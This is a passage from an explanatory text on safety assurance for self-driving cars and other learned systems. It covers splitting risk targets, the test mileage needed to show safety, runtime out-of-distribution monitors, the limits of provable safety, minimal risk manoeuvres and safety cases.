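For the stop-sign detector, the difficulty begins before anyone trains a model. The ISO/PAS 8800 process starts from measurable targets for the AI component, so somebody must first split the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into those targets. Werling and colleagues, who describe the safety work behind BMW's first system that lets drivers take their eyes off the road, consider this the hardest step and object that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes it is already complete. ISO/PAS 8800 leaves the step to ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. In their view, ISO 26262 can't handle components that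 always have some error rate, while ISO 21448 calls for the split but "stays vague on how to accomplish that".

This gap matters less with an attentive driver, who corrects most errors. Engineers can then set a modest target for the whole car, such as Werling and colleagues' example of one lane-keeping failure in 1,000 hours, and check it on the road. Without that driver, the target is far stricter, and engineers have to divide it among all the components.

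The split is difficult because it depends on how components fail together. Suppose the car has to meet the invented target of missing at most 1 stop sign in 10,000, and it has a map that lists 99% of stop signs as well as a detector. If the map and the detector fail independently, the detector can miss 1 sign in 100 and the car still meets the target. But the signs missing from the map may be temporary ones at roadworks, which are also the most likely to be dirty, crooked or half hidden. If the detector misses a tenth of those, the car misses 1 sign in 1,000, ten times the limit. The detector could still miss no more than 1 in 100 of all signs, so its developers could meet their own target without learning that it was too loose.

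Werling and colleagues are promoting their own framework, which estimates the split by statistical simulation, but their objection is hard to dismiss because Paterson and colleagues openly concede the point. Their first AMLAS argument includes the assumption that the system safety process has identified the right requirements for the component. That is a reasonable starting point for a method about learned components, but it means a team can follow ISO/PAS 8800 or AMLAS faithfully and produce good evidence for a number with no sound connection to the risk on the road.

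Even a good split would leave some weaknesses of neural networks without adequate rules. Pavlitska and colleagues concluded in April 2026 that existing standards do not fully cover the five limitations they examined, even though UL 4600 addresses each of them. In their assessment, ISO/PAS 8800 does not address plausibility, the problem of networks producing impossible results with high confidence, such as a pedestrian floating in mid-air.

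The paper's own risk assessment shows how hard it is to do better. From the risk of poor performance on unfamiliar data, it derives the safety goal that a car must reliably detect objects in "previously unseen driving scenarios". That is the right goal for an open world, but to turn it into a percentage of frames, engineers would need to know how often such scenarios occur and what they contain.

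## How much safety testing can show

Engineers could avoid splitting a risk target among components by building the whole car, driving it and counting the collisions. This works well for common events, but measuring rare ones requires driving enormous distances. Werling and colleagues use the term "approval trap" for when a manufacturer finishes the car and only then finds that it needs a large fleet and many years of driving to show that the car is reasonably safe.

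### Distance without a collision

Suppose a car has collisions independently of each other, at an average rate of r per kilometre. The chance that it drives d kilometres without one is

P(no collision) = e^(−rd)

A clean test is convincing only if an unsafe car would probably have failed it. Engineers therefore choose a small probability a, such as 5%, and drive far enough that a car with exactly the highest tolerable rate would have only that chance of a clean run. Setting e^(−rd) equal to a and solving for d gives

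d = −ln(a) / r

For 95% confidence, a is 0.05 and −ln(a) is almost exactly 3, so the car has to cover about three times the average distance between collisions at the tolerable rate. If that rate is one collision in 3.85 million km, the test takes 11.5 million km. A hundred cars driving day and night at 40 km/h would finish in four months.

The 95% is the chance that a car exactly at the limit would fail the test, not the chance that a car that passes is within the limit. If twenty manufacturers each tested a car exactly at the limit, one of them would get a clean run on average.

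Deaths are much rarer than collisions. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026) puts the American rate at 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, or one per 146 million km. The same hundred cars would need 12.5 years to show a lower rate, even if nobody died during the test. One death would increase the required distance by more than half.

| Highest tolerable rate | Distance with no events | Distance with one event |
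|---|---|---|
| One collision in 3.85 million km | 11.5 million km | 18.3 million km |
| One death in 146 million km | 438 million km | 694 million km |

As human drivers become safer, the test gets longer. For the first half of 2026, NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* gives a rate of 1.02 deaths per 100 million miles, which would require a test of 473 million km. The full-year figure is the better target, because the rate was also lower in the first half of 2025 than in the second. Both figures count deaths. Because one crash can kill several people, fatal crashes are somewhat rarer than deaths, so a test that counted crashes would have to be longer.

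### What the formula assumes

The formula assumes that the system stays the same throughout the test. A manufacturer that updated its software every month would release 150 versions in 12.5 years, and each would cover only about 3 million km. Strictly, the count starts again with every version, unless the developers can show that the change didn't make the car more dangerous.

The car must also meet the same mix of conditions in the test as in use. Suppose it has one collision per 10 million km on dry roads and one per 500,000 km in heavy rain (invented numbers). The rows below differ only in how often it rains.

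| Share of driving in heavy rain | Average distance between collisions |
|---|---|
| 1%, as in the test | 8.4 million km |
| 10%, as in use | 3.4 million km |

The car easily meets a target of one collision in 3.85 million km during the test but misses it in use. Engineers could correct for this if they knew how often every relevant condition occurs, but in an open world they don't. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (2023) concludes that any measured failure rate for such a system is only an approximation, because it depends on the distribution of triggering conditions, which may be unknown.

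Finally, the formula treats collisions as independent. A learned detector that fails at a particular junction tends to fail there every time, and one snowstorm can cause several crashes in a day. Driving the same commute 10,000 times therefore provides much less evidence of safety than the total mileage suggests.

### Testing redundant parts separately

Engineers can reduce the distance by giving the car several sensors and measuring how often each one fails. Werling and colleagues describe a car that has a camera, a lidar and a radar, and brakes if at least two of them detect a pedestrian ahead. A single sensor's error therefore cannot prevent a necessary stop or cause a needless one.

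In their example, the sensors miss the pedestrian 0, 1 and 2 times in 1,000 encounters. A sensor with no misses so far could still miss one in future, so they estimate each sensor's chance of a miss as

(misses + 1) / (encounters + 2)

This gives 1, 2 and 3 in 1,002. If the sensors fail independently, the chance that at least two of them miss the same pedestrian is

p = p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃ ≈ 0.000011

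Engineers who tested only the complete car would need about 100,000 encounters without a failure to reach the same estimate, so testing the sensors separately reduces the data by a factor of 100. Werling and colleagues chose the numbers for clarity at some cost in realism. (A later example in the same paper prints the three sensor estimates ten times too small.)

The reduction in testing depends on the sensors failing independently. If each sensor misses 1 pedestrian in 10,000 and some of those misses have a common cause, all three sensors will miss the same pedestrian in those cases.

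| Share of misses with a common cause | Chance that the vote fails |
|---|---|
| None | 3 in 100 million |
| 1% | 1 in a million |
| 10% | 1 in 100,000 |

The first row is 3p², the chance that some pair of sensors fails together by coincidence. In the other rows, nearly all the risk comes from the common cause, whose probability is p multiplied by the share of misses it causes. If a common cause is behind only 1% of misses, the vote is about 34 times more likely to fail.

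Such a small share is also very hard to rule out by testing. By the formula for clean tests, engineers need 3 million encounters to show that all three sensors fail together less than once in a million. To prove independence, they therefore have to collect the data that redundancy was supposed to make unnecessary. Otherwise they must argue from the design, for example that the sensors use different physical principles and that their software was trained on different data. Werling and colleagues mention standard models for dependent failures but acknowledge that the dependence is difficult to estimate from so few failures.

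Sensors that work on different physical principles are also less independent than one might expect. Radar and lidar can both struggle to distinguish a stationary object from the background, so Werling and colleagues estimate each sensor's performance separately for each type of scenario. Dependence extends beyond the sensors, as in the earlier example of rain, which both delays detection and lengthens braking.

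### Modelling what the tests have in common

BMW's framework deals with dependence by looking for the conditions that affect each part of the car and including them in a model. The choice of experiments matters a great deal. In one example with artificial data, engineers want to know what affects the distance at which a sensor detects a vehicle partly blocking the lane. They consider the other vehicle's sideways position and angle, their own car's speed, and rain.

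The engineers first change one factor at a time, in 100 experiments, and find that position and speed matter. They then try all 16 combinations of high and low values, six times each. In these 96 experiments, they find that the angle also has an effect, which varies with speed. They missed this in the first series because they had varied the angle only at low speed, where it made no difference.

The engineers put these relationships into a Bayesian network, the diagram of causes described earlier, and simulate the scenario 100,000 times with randomly drawn speeds, angles, detection distances and braking errors. The estimated chance of a severe or fatal injury is 5.6 in 100,000 encounters. At one encounter every 50 hours, that is about 1.1 injuries per million hours. The example's benchmark for human drivers is 0.15 per million hours, so this scenario alone produces more than seven times the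 injuries the benchmark allows in total.

A test drive would have taken 20 million hours to show that the car met that benchmark. The simulation is much quicker, and it also shows the engineers that the car's speed accounts for most of the risk and that more precise braking would do little to reduce it. They therefore limit how much faster the car may drive than the traffic in the next lane.

The simulated figure has a margin of error of about 20%, but this covers only the randomness of the simulation. If the engineers left a common cause out of the network, the estimate could be wrong by far more. This danger is smaller for the system that BMW developed with the framework than it would be for a car in a city, because BMW's system drives only in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h.

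Most of the framework's statistical methods would work for other machines, but the data would be harder to get. BMW could use its customers' cars to learn how often scenarios occur and which speeds and positions are typical. A company building its first hospital delivery robot has no such fleet, so it would have to replace many of those measurements with guesses.

### Estimating collisions from near misses

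Testers can also reduce the driving they need by recording near misses, which are more frequent than collisions. They can then use extreme value theory, a branch of statistics, to estimate the rate of collisions from the near misses. Hydrologists use the same theory to estimate the chance of a flood higher than any on record.

Engineers first need a measure of closeness, such as the time to collision, which is how long two vehicles would take to collide if neither changed speed or direction. They choose a threshold, perhaps 1.5 seconds, and record how far below it each near miss falls. For a high enough threshold, the theory predicts that these amounts follow a particular family of curves:

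P(more than x below the threshold) = (1 + ξx/σ)^(−1/ξ)

Engineers fit the scale σ and the shape ξ to the data. A collision is a near miss in which the time reaches zero, so they extend the curve to x = 1.5 seconds to estimate the probability of a collision.

This extrapolation is very sensitive to the shape. Suppose the car has one near miss per 1,000 km and σ is 0.2 seconds. (When ξ is zero, the formula becomes e^(−x/σ).)

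| Shape ξ | Near misses per collision | Distance per collision |
|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 1 million | 1 billion km |
| 0 | 1,800 | 1.8 million km |
| 0.1 | 270 | 270,000 km |

After 400,000 km the engineers would have about 400 near misses, enough to estimate ξ to within about 0.1. If their best estimate were 0, all three rows would be plausible. Errors in σ would partly offset errors in ξ, but the range would still be more than a hundredfold. The method saves a lot of driving when the engineers only want to compare two versions of a car or notice that one is getting worse, but it is much weaker as proof that a car meets a strict target.

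Extreme value theory also assumes that collisions are more extreme versions of the recorded near misses. That is reasonable for a car that sometimes brakes a little late, but a car that doesn't recognise a pedestrian at all may go straight from normal driving to a collision. If the engineers rely on the car's own sensors to record near misses, the data will also leave out any pedestrian the car passed closely without detecting. The theory is therefore least useful for the unfamiliar situations that make an open world difficult.

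### When a simulator is good enough

With enough computers, engineers can simulate 438 million km of driving in far less than 12.5 years. But a clean result would show only that the simulated car is safe among simulated road users, so engineers also need evidence that the simulator is realistic.

ISO published a specification for that evidence in November 2026. Highways News' *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published* describes ISO/PAS 34506 as the first international scheme for qualifying virtual test environments for automated vehicles. It covers the simulator's performance, how developers built it, and how engineers use it. Use should be assessed separately because a simulator may reproduce braking accurately but sun glare on a camera poorly.

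The ISO/PAS 34506 specification supports a new UN regulation on automated driving, No. 185, which requires manufacturers to combine virtual, track and road tests and show that their test environments are credible. Following the specification can help manufacturers show this credibility but doesn't replace the regulation's own requirements. Highways News reports that the specification's principles can apply to ships and aircraft, which makes it one of the few recent documents from the car industry designed with other sectors in mind.

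Qualifying a simulator still depends on comparing it with reality. Werling and colleagues recommend running some of the same scenarios with a simplified model and with the actual vehicle, to check that they behave alike. When engineers run the car's real software in a simulator, they have to add the sensor errors and failures they measured in physical tests, because the simulator otherwise gives the software a perfect view of the road. They have no measured errors to add for a kind of object that no sensor has yet recorded. A simulator can therefore multiply the evidence from physical tests many times over, but it is less reliable in conditions those tests did not cover.

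### Allowing for doubtful evidence

Test results can mislead even when there are many of them. Suppose a model passes 19,800 of 20,000 tests, or 99%, against a target of 98%. With so many tests, sampling error is less than 0.2 percentage points, so the model seems to meet the target easily.

But some of the labels may be wrong, and the test data may not represent the conditions of use. If the engineers can't trust 400 of the results, and the model passes 99% of the rest, the true pass rate could be above or below the target.

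| If the 400 doubtful tests were really | Overall pass rate |
|---|---|
| All passes | 99% |
| All failures | 97% |

Ten times as many tests from the same source would not change this range, because 2% of them would still be doubtful. The engineers would do better to check a sample of the labels or collect data from places missing from the first set.

Burton, Herd and Zacchi (2024) developed a method that takes uncertainty into account when engineers use measurements to judge whether a model meets its safety requirements. It uses subjective logic, which expresses a judgement as amounts of belief, disbelief and uncertainty that add up to 1. The less the engineers trust the evidence, the more weight they give to uncertainty.

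In *Can you trust your ML metrics?*, Herd and Burton (2024) experimented with common performance measures and found that single figures tend to overestimate how well a model performs. Adjusting such figures downwards is therefore usually right, but the size of the adjustment depends on how much doubt the engineers admit. A team that wants its system to pass can keep the adjustment small by rating its labels as excellent. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* acknowledges that numerical confidence scores for safety arguments also involve subjective judgement. It recommends restricting the conditions in which a system operates to offset the remaining uncertainty, and loosening the restrictions only as experience in the field increases confidence.

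### Crash records of driverless fleets

Driverless taxis now provide evidence that no test programme could. They carry passengers on real streets, so they meet situations that test designers may not have listed, such as a poster with a stop sign on it, as often as those situations occur.

In 2025, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues at Waymo published a peer-reviewed study comparing the crash rates of Waymo's cars with those of human drivers in the same places, on the same types of road and in the same types of vehicle. It covered 56.7 million miles that the cars drove with no one at the wheel in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin, up to the end of January 2025. Waymo's cars had significantly fewer crashes with any reported injury, with an airbag deployment, and with a suspected serious injury or death.

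The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections:

| Intersection crashes | Reduction compared with human drivers | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 96% | 87% to 99% |
| Airbag deployed | 91% | 76% to 98% |

Even the smallest reductions in these intervals are large. Chance can't plausibly explain them, and an error in the human benchmark would have to be very large to account for them. The study also divided crashes into 11 types and found none in which Waymo's cars did significantly worse, although the data on the rarer types were too limited to rule out a modest increase. This is strong evidence that, in those cities and during that period, the cars injured fewer people than human drivers would have.

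The record is much less informative about deaths. At the national average of 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would cause about 0.6 deaths in 56.7 million miles, so a fleet with the same rate would have a 54% chance of recording none. A fleet would need to drive 272 million miles without a death to show that its rate was lower. Fewer injuries probably mean fewer deaths, but deaths may not fall by the same proportion, since a car could avoid most minor collisions and still fail in rare cases at high speed. Waymo's public service did not yet use motorways during this period.

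The results are also an average over successive versions of the software. They show that the company's process for developing and releasing them had worked well up to then, which is a good reason to expect the next version to be safe, but doesn't rule out a new fault in a particular update.

A new city raises the same problem as the rainy roads earlier, because conditions there may differ from those in the driving record. A company moving from Phoenix to a city with heavy snow could at least check common outcomes, such as injury crashes, quickly. If human drivers there have, say, four injury crashes per million miles, 750,000 miles without one would show at 95% confidence that the company's cars have a lower rate. Evidence on deaths would still take years, and the company would need permission to carry passengers before it had either kind of evidence.

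Engineers can apply the same formula to other machines by changing the unit. To show that a surgical robot causes a certain injury in fewer than 1 in 10,000 operations, a hospital group would need about 30,000 operations without that injury. Surgeons' records could supply a human benchmark. Makers of household robots have no good equivalent, because nobody records how many hours people spend on chores such as carrying laundry downstairs, or how often they knock over a child while doing them.

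## Recognising unfamiliar situations in operation

No test programme covers everything in an open world, so engineers also rely on runtime monitors, which make the machine slow down, hand over control or stop when a measurement crosses a threshold. This protects people only if the monitor detects the problem, raises few enough false alarms, and triggers a response safer than carrying on.

### What a monitor can check

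*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) divides monitors for learned components into three kinds. An operational design domain (ODD) monitor checks whether the machine is still within the conditions it was designed for, usually with fixed rules and data from other sensors. An out-of-distribution monitor checks whether an input is unlike the model's training data. A model-scope monitor looks for signs that the model itself is failing, such as low confidence, unusual activity inside the network, or an object that vanishes from one frame to the next.

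For the stop-sign detector, an ODD monitor could check whether the fog is thicker than the car's limits allow. An out-of-distribution monitor could detect that the camera image is much brighter than any training image. A model-scope monitor could detect that a sign keeps appearing and disappearing in the detector's output. Engineers can also compare separate channels, such as by checking the detector against a map that shows a stop sign at the next junction.

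A car needs several of these checks because they detect different things. An electric scooter on a sunny day is within the ODD even if the detector's training data contained none. A model can also handle an unfamiliar image correctly and get a familiar one wrong. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) criticises researchers who treat "unfamiliar" as meaning "unsafe".

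For automated driving, ISO/TS 5083 includes an example design that adapts the car's tactical decisions to changes in its capabilities. A car with a dirty camera might leave a larger gap and stop overtaking. The example designs are only informative, so a manufacturer can choose a different one. The specification also covers measures outside the driving system, such as training for users and instructions for first responders, as well as field monitoring, inspection and repair after release.

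### Scores and thresholds

An out-of-distribution detector gives each input a score, which should be low for familiar inputs and high for unfamiliar ones, and raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold. Dietterich (2025), in *Can We Make Machine Learning Safe for Safety-Critical Systems?*, describes two basic kinds of score. One is the distance from the new input x to the nearest training example:

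score(x) = min d(x, xᵢ)

The other uses a probability model P fitted to the training data:

score(x) = −log P(x)

Comparing images pixel by pixel is not much use, because moving a sign slightly to the left changes thousands of pixels. Detectors therefore often compare features, the numbers that a neural network computes from an image before producing its answer. But a network learns only the features it needs for its task, and these may not separate new things from familiar ones.

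Dietterich illustrates the problem with a network that was trained on six kinds of object and then given images of four others. Training had moved the six known kinds away from the centre of the learned feature space. Most of the new images stayed near the centre, but the rest landed among the known kinds, where no distance score could distinguish them. A stop sign on a poster could cause the same problem, because a network that has learned to recognise stop signs as red octagons with white letters may score the poster as completely familiar.

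One remedy is to use features from a very large model trained on as many kinds of image as possible. Dietterich expects such a model to have suitable features even for a vehicle it has never seen, such as a one-wheeled electric board. Another is to change how the network is trained. Ordinary training rewards only correct answers on familiar data, so the network can be very confident about things it has never seen. In *Foundations of Unknown-aware Machine Learning*, Du (2025) trains networks both to answer correctly on familiar data and to handle everything else reliably.

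Since nobody has examples of the unknown, Du generates artificial ones, either as points in the feature space or as images from a generative model. Some of the tests used a network trained on driving scenes, with unfamiliar objects taken from two general photo collections. Those photographs probably differ from street scenes in more ways than a new kind of scooter would, so they are likely easier to detect than the scooter would be. Hodge and colleagues list unfamiliar inputs that closely resemble familiar ones as an unsolved problem.

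### Alarms per hour

Even a very accurate detector raises mostly false alarms if unfamiliar situations are rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a detector checks ten frames a second, catches 99% of unfamiliar frames and raises a false alarm on 1% of familiar ones. If one frame in 100,000 is unfamiliar, the detector raises about 360 false alarms an hour and one genuine alarm every three hours. The chance that any given alarm is genuine is

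P(unfamiliar | alarm) = (0.99 × 0.00001) / (0.99 × 0.00001 + 0.01 × 0.99999) ≈ 0.001

or about 1 in 1,000.

Engineers can raise the threshold to reduce false alarms, but the detector then misses more unfamiliar frames. The table shows this trade-off for this detector, assuming the scores of familiar and unfamiliar frames both follow bell curves of the same width.

| False alarms | Unfamiliar frames caught |
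|---|---|
| 360 an hour | 99% |
| 1 an hour | 73% |
| 1 in 1,000 hours | 22% |

They can also wait for several alarms in a row. Three false alarms in a row would occur only about once every 28 hours at the original threshold if false alarms were independent, but they cluster, as false detections of stop signs do.

How many false alarms are tolerable depends on what the car does about them. A response does more good than harm only if

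P(genuine alarm) × harm prevented > harm caused by the response

If 1 alarm in 1,000 is genuine, the response has to be at least 1,000 times less harmful than the accident it prevents, even if every genuine alarm would otherwise have led to an accident. Easing off the accelerator might be mild enough, but braking hard on a motorway probably wouldn't be.

### Recent experiments

Dario and colleagues tested their three kinds of monitor on a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. They trained the network on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways and tested it on 2,212 images of 79 other runways, where it made an error on 20.2% of images. Their out-of-distribution monitor was deliberately simple. It measured brightness, saturation, the amount of edges and entropy (how varied the pixel values are), and rejected images with extreme values on these measures.

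The middle columns below are shares of all test images. The last column is calculated from them and gives the error rate among the images that the monitors let through.

| Monitors | Errors caught | Correct results rejected | Errors among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 20.2% |
| ODD | 4.6% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
| Out-of-distribution | 4.1% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
| Model-scope | 4.0% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
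| All three | 9.7% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

Together, the monitors caught nearly half of the errors, which sounds useful until one counts the images they threw away. They rejected 41% of all images, and rejecting that many at random would have caught 8.2% instead of 9.7%. Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors reject too many good results for safety-critical use. (An ODD monitor has a further purpose, which is to enforce the operating limits whether or not the network is wrong.)

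The out-of-distribution monitor was much more active on deliberately damaged images. With the strongest change in brightness it caught every error, but only because it rejected every image. With light noise it rejected 99.8% of images, although the network still got 68% of them right. With a medium "frosted" blur it caught fewer than one error in six. The four image properties evidently respond strongly to some kinds of damage and hardly at all to others.

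Yang and Wang (2025), in *Taming Silent Failures*, got much better figures with a monitor that enforces a written rule. Their system, FAME, translates safety requirements into formulas about how signals may change over time and generates a small program to check them. In the experiment, the rule required the detector to report any pedestrian within 30 metres ahead with a confidence above 0.8 in at least 90% of frames. The program used less than 0.1% of the detector's computing time.

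Yang and Wang ran 100 ordinary scenes in a driving simulator and 100 difficult ones with rain, fog, glare or partly hidden pedestrians. The detector broke the rule in 31 of the difficult scenes without any internal sign of trouble, and FAME detected 29 of these failures. In one, glare from a low sun made the detector lose a pedestrian for 12 frames, and FAME flagged that a tracked pedestrian had disappeared. FAME raised no false alarms in the ordinary scenes.

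These samples are too small to support firm conclusions. With 29 out of 31 detected, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 79% to 99%. Yang and Wang calculate that the false alarm rate could be as high as 3.6% per scene. If a scene lasted a minute, that would allow about two false alarms an hour. The test is also partly circular, because breaking the rule is both what counted as a failure and what FAME looks for.

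The two missed failures are more informative. In both, the detector confidently classed a pedestrian as something else, such as a statue. Yang and Wang propose a rule that forbids classing a pedestrian as a statue. A simulator can check this rule because it has a record of which objects are pedestrians, but a car on the road would need a second, independent way of recognising people.

*EvoEye* (2026) describes a monitor that tracks the behaviour of the whole driving system and improves itself using simulated scenarios. Its experiments on motorway cut-ins and unprotected intersections compare the monitor with time to collision, a set of fixed safety rules and a learned failure predictor. But a monitor that changes also needs fresh assurance. Hodge and colleagues warn that continual learning in a detector can widen the semantic gap, because it changes the detector's behaviour after engineers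 have specified it.

*Drive the Thoughts* (2026) tests a monitor that checks whether a driving model's written reasoning matches its planned path. It evaluates nine versions of the monitor on 117 hazardous or unusual scenes, and measures whether each is fast enough for a model that makes ten plans a second. A mismatch is a reasonable warning sign, but a match is weak evidence that the model has read the scene correctly, because the reasoning and the path can share the same error. If the model mistakes a poster for a real stop sign, gives the sign as its reason for stopping, and then brakes, the monitor would find no mismatch.

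### Proof and its assumptions

Detectors have missed some unfamiliar situations in tests, so some researchers would prefer a proof of safety. In a reply to David Manheim's LessWrong forum post *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars* (2024), Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher at Oregon State University, argues that nobody can prove safety in an open world.

A self-driving car can be careful at the right moments only if its perception system estimates its uncertainty accurately. Dietterich considers this problem solved for uncertainty caused by random variation in familiar conditions. To detect unfamiliar situations, however, the system needs features that distinguish them from familiar ones, and nobody can guarantee that a network has learned such features. The car must also predict how things will move, including toddlers, kangaroos and people on newly invented vehicles. Proving the car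 safe would therefore require perfect knowledge of the gaps in the model, which Dietterich considers impossible.

Manheim agrees about open worlds in general but defends a narrower claim, that engineers could use simple code to check an unproven driving model's commands and block any that would break a set of formal rules. The proposed rules, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, cover things like following distance and right of way. If the sensors are correct and other road users' behaviour matches the rules' assumptions, a car that obeys the rules will not cause a crash. Dietterich suggested calling this "provable safety modulo assumptions" and measuring progress by how far researchers can reduce the assumptions. Manheim liked the idea and changed the post's title.

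A simplified rule shows what such a proof is worth. A car with speed v, reaction time ρ and braking b can stop within

d = vρ + v²/(2b)

At 15 metres per second, with a reaction time of half a second and braking of 6 metres per second squared, the stopping distance d is 26 metres. Code that always kept this distance from stationary obstacles would provably avoid hitting them. On ice, where the car might brake at only 2 metres per second squared, it would need 64 metres to stop, so it would hit the obstacle even though the proof was still valid.

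Readers of the post raised several objections, including the problem of slippery roads. Manheim had written that such cars would "only have accidents" if their sensors were wrong. After a commenter pointed out that real pedestrians don't follow the rules, Manheim changed "have" to "cause" and added exceptions for people who jump out in front of the car. Another commenter expected that the blocking code would either be too strict for the car to drive well or allow actions that nobody could prove safe. Manheim replied that most of the rules require only simple checks on speed and distance.

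A limited guarantee does not always depend on recognising unfamiliar situations, although Dietterich is right that a complete proof does. The guard on the battery estimator works from voltage and temperature, whether or not the network has seen similar conditions. Likewise, a car programmed not to enter any space where its lidar detects a solid object does not need to identify the object, though it still needs to predict whether the object will move.

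The weakest point in Manheim's reply is the assumption that the sensors are correct. In a car with a learned detector, this means assuming that the detector never misses a pedestrian or mistakes a poster for a sign, which excludes most of what makes an open world difficult. A narrower assumption is more useful. Engineers can't check that a detector recognises every possible pedestrian, but they can test whether a lidar detects solid objects above a certain size within 40 metres. This is progress, but they still need evidence of how often the narrower assumption fails, and for rare failures that again requires enormous amounts of testing.

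Dietterich instead treats safety as something people must control for as long as the machine is in use. They watch for anomalies and near misses, diagnose the causes and change the design. Near misses are not always obvious. A car may pass a pedestrian with the required 2 metres to spare only because the pedestrian saw it coming and jumped aside. Dietterich proposes using a causal model to calculate what would have happened if the pedestrian had stayed put.

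### When stopping is dangerous

When an automated car can no longer drive safely, regulations require a minimal risk manoeuvre, which brings it to a stop in a "minimal risk condition". In *Automated vehicles*, Kröger and Brettin (2026) list nearly 30 reasons for such a manoeuvre, including hardware faults, lost radio contact, flash ice and passengers who interfere with the controls. They stress that "minimal" means only the lowest risk available at the time, which may still be unacceptable.

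Stopping is usually a good response on a quiet city street, where traffic is slow and drivers are used to stationary cars. Stopping in a motorway lane is dangerous because of the difference in speed, so the car should try to reach the hard shoulder. If it has already stopped in the lane, a remote operator may try to move it, but the connection could fail or the faulty car could swerve into the next lane. Kröger and Brettin conclude that the operator may have to choose between two unacceptable risks. They suggest restricting the ODD so that a car drives only where it could stop at an acceptable risk.

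After a car has stopped, EU rules allow it to leave its position only once a self-check or an operator confirms that the cause has gone. Kröger and Brettin found no detailed requirements for getting it back into traffic, or for removing it if the cause remains. If several cars in a fleet stop at once, there may not be enough room for them on the shoulder. This could happen if the monitor in every car reacts to the same sudden fog.

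Other machines and places need different responses:

| Situation | What an immediate stop would do | What has to keep working |
|---|---|---|
| Car on a quiet street | Hold up traffic | Brakes and warning lights |
| Car in a motorway lane | Leave it in the path of fast traffic | Enough steering and sensing to reach the shoulder |
| Vehicle on a railway crossing | Leave it in the path of a train | Enough power and steering to clear the tracks |
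| Aircraft in flight | It can't stop in the air | Everything needed to fly on and land |
| Surgical robot during an operation | Possibly leave an instrument in the patient or a vessel bleeding | Safe control of the instruments until a surgeon takes over |

Yang and Wang distinguish three kinds of response: switching to a safe state, switching to a backup that keeps the machine running, and continuing with reduced performance. Their example of a safe state for a medical device is to halt treatment and alert a clinician. That would suit a device whose treatment can be safely interrupted, but a pump that maintains a patient's blood pressure has to keep running until the clinician arrives.

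Methods for detecting unfamiliar situations transfer fairly well from cars to other machines, since engineers can score a camera image in much the same way on a road, a runway or an operating table. Methods for responding to them transfer much less well. A car on a quiet street may need its fallback for ten seconds, while an airliner over the ocean may need one for hours. Engineers must therefore show that the airliner's fallback can do most of the original job, possibly in the same unfamiliar conditions that triggered it.

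## Safety cases, approval and change after release

A developer with hazard analyses, test results and runtime monitors still has to decide whether they justify releasing the machine. The safety case sets out the grounds for that decision. Regulators of driverless cars increasingly base approval on the safety case because they have no single test that distinguishes safe cars from unsafe ones.

### How a safety case is built

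A safety case consists of claims, arguments, evidence and assumptions. A claim is a statement about the system that could turn out to be false. Evidence is a record, such as a set of test results, that is relevant to the claim. The argument is the reasoning for why the evidence supports the claim, and an assumption is something the argument depends on but nobody has shown to be true.

Here is a small part of a safety case for a car that stops if either its map or its detector reports a stop sign. It uses the invented numbers from earlier.

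| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | The car misses at most 1 stop sign in 10,000 |
| Argument | The car misses a sign only if the map lacks it and the detector fails to find it, and 1/100 × 1/100 = 1/10,000 |
| Evidence | A street survey shows that the map lacks 1 sign in 100; tests show that the detector misses 1 in 100 |
| Assumption | The detector does as well on signs that the map lacks as on other signs |

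Engineers usually draw the case as a tree, with the main claim at the top and the evidence at the bottom. If the street survey goes out of date, a reviewer can follow its branch upwards and see which claims have lost their support.

A well-organised safety case can still support a false conclusion. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Its safety case had been completed the year before. *The Nimrod Review* (Charles Haddon-Cave, 2009) found that the people who prepared it had assumed the aircraft was safe because the type had flown for decades, and had treated the work as paperwork to support that assumption.

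### Topics instead of methods

UL 4600, first published in 2020, requires the developer of an autonomous product to write a safety case and have it independently assessed. Most of the standard is a list of topics that the case must address, including the operating domain, machine learning, maintenance, software tools and the behaviour of people near the vehicle. Each topic has more specific prompts, graded from mandatory to recommended. For some grades, a developer may leave out a prompt if they explain why it doesn't fit the product.

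For the stop-sign detector, the developer has to show that the training data is adequate but can choose how. This avoids a problem with ISO 26262, whose tables list many techniques that don't apply to a learned component. Methods for testing neural networks also change faster than a committee can revise a standard, but developers will still need to show that their data is adequate.

This flexibility means that two companies can both conform with safety cases of very different quality. UL 4600 also doesn't set an acceptable level of risk, so a lot depends on the assessor. Its list contains only topics that somebody thought of. UL 4600 partly makes up for this by requiring safety performance indicators, which are measurements taken in service and tied to particular claims. An indicator can show that a claim is false even if nobody yet knows why.

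### Writing objections into the case

A defeater is a stated reason to doubt part of a safety case. It may be a reason to think a claim is false, to doubt the evidence, or to think the claim does not follow even if the evidence is sound. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby made defeaters central to Assurance 2.0, a method they introduced in *Assurance 2.0: A Manifesto* (2020).

The aim is an "indefeasible" argument, meaning that after a serious search, the developers know of no unanswered objection, or "defeater", that would change the decision. They can refute a defeater with further argument and evidence, which may face defeaters of their own. If they can't refute it, they have to change the system, weaken the claim, or accept the defeater as a residual doubt if they judge the risk small enough. In every case, they keep the defeater on record for the next reviewer.

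Bloomfield and Rushby also want developers to ask how well a piece of evidence separates a true claim from a false one. One way to measure this is the ratio

P(evidence | claim is true) / P(evidence | claim is false)

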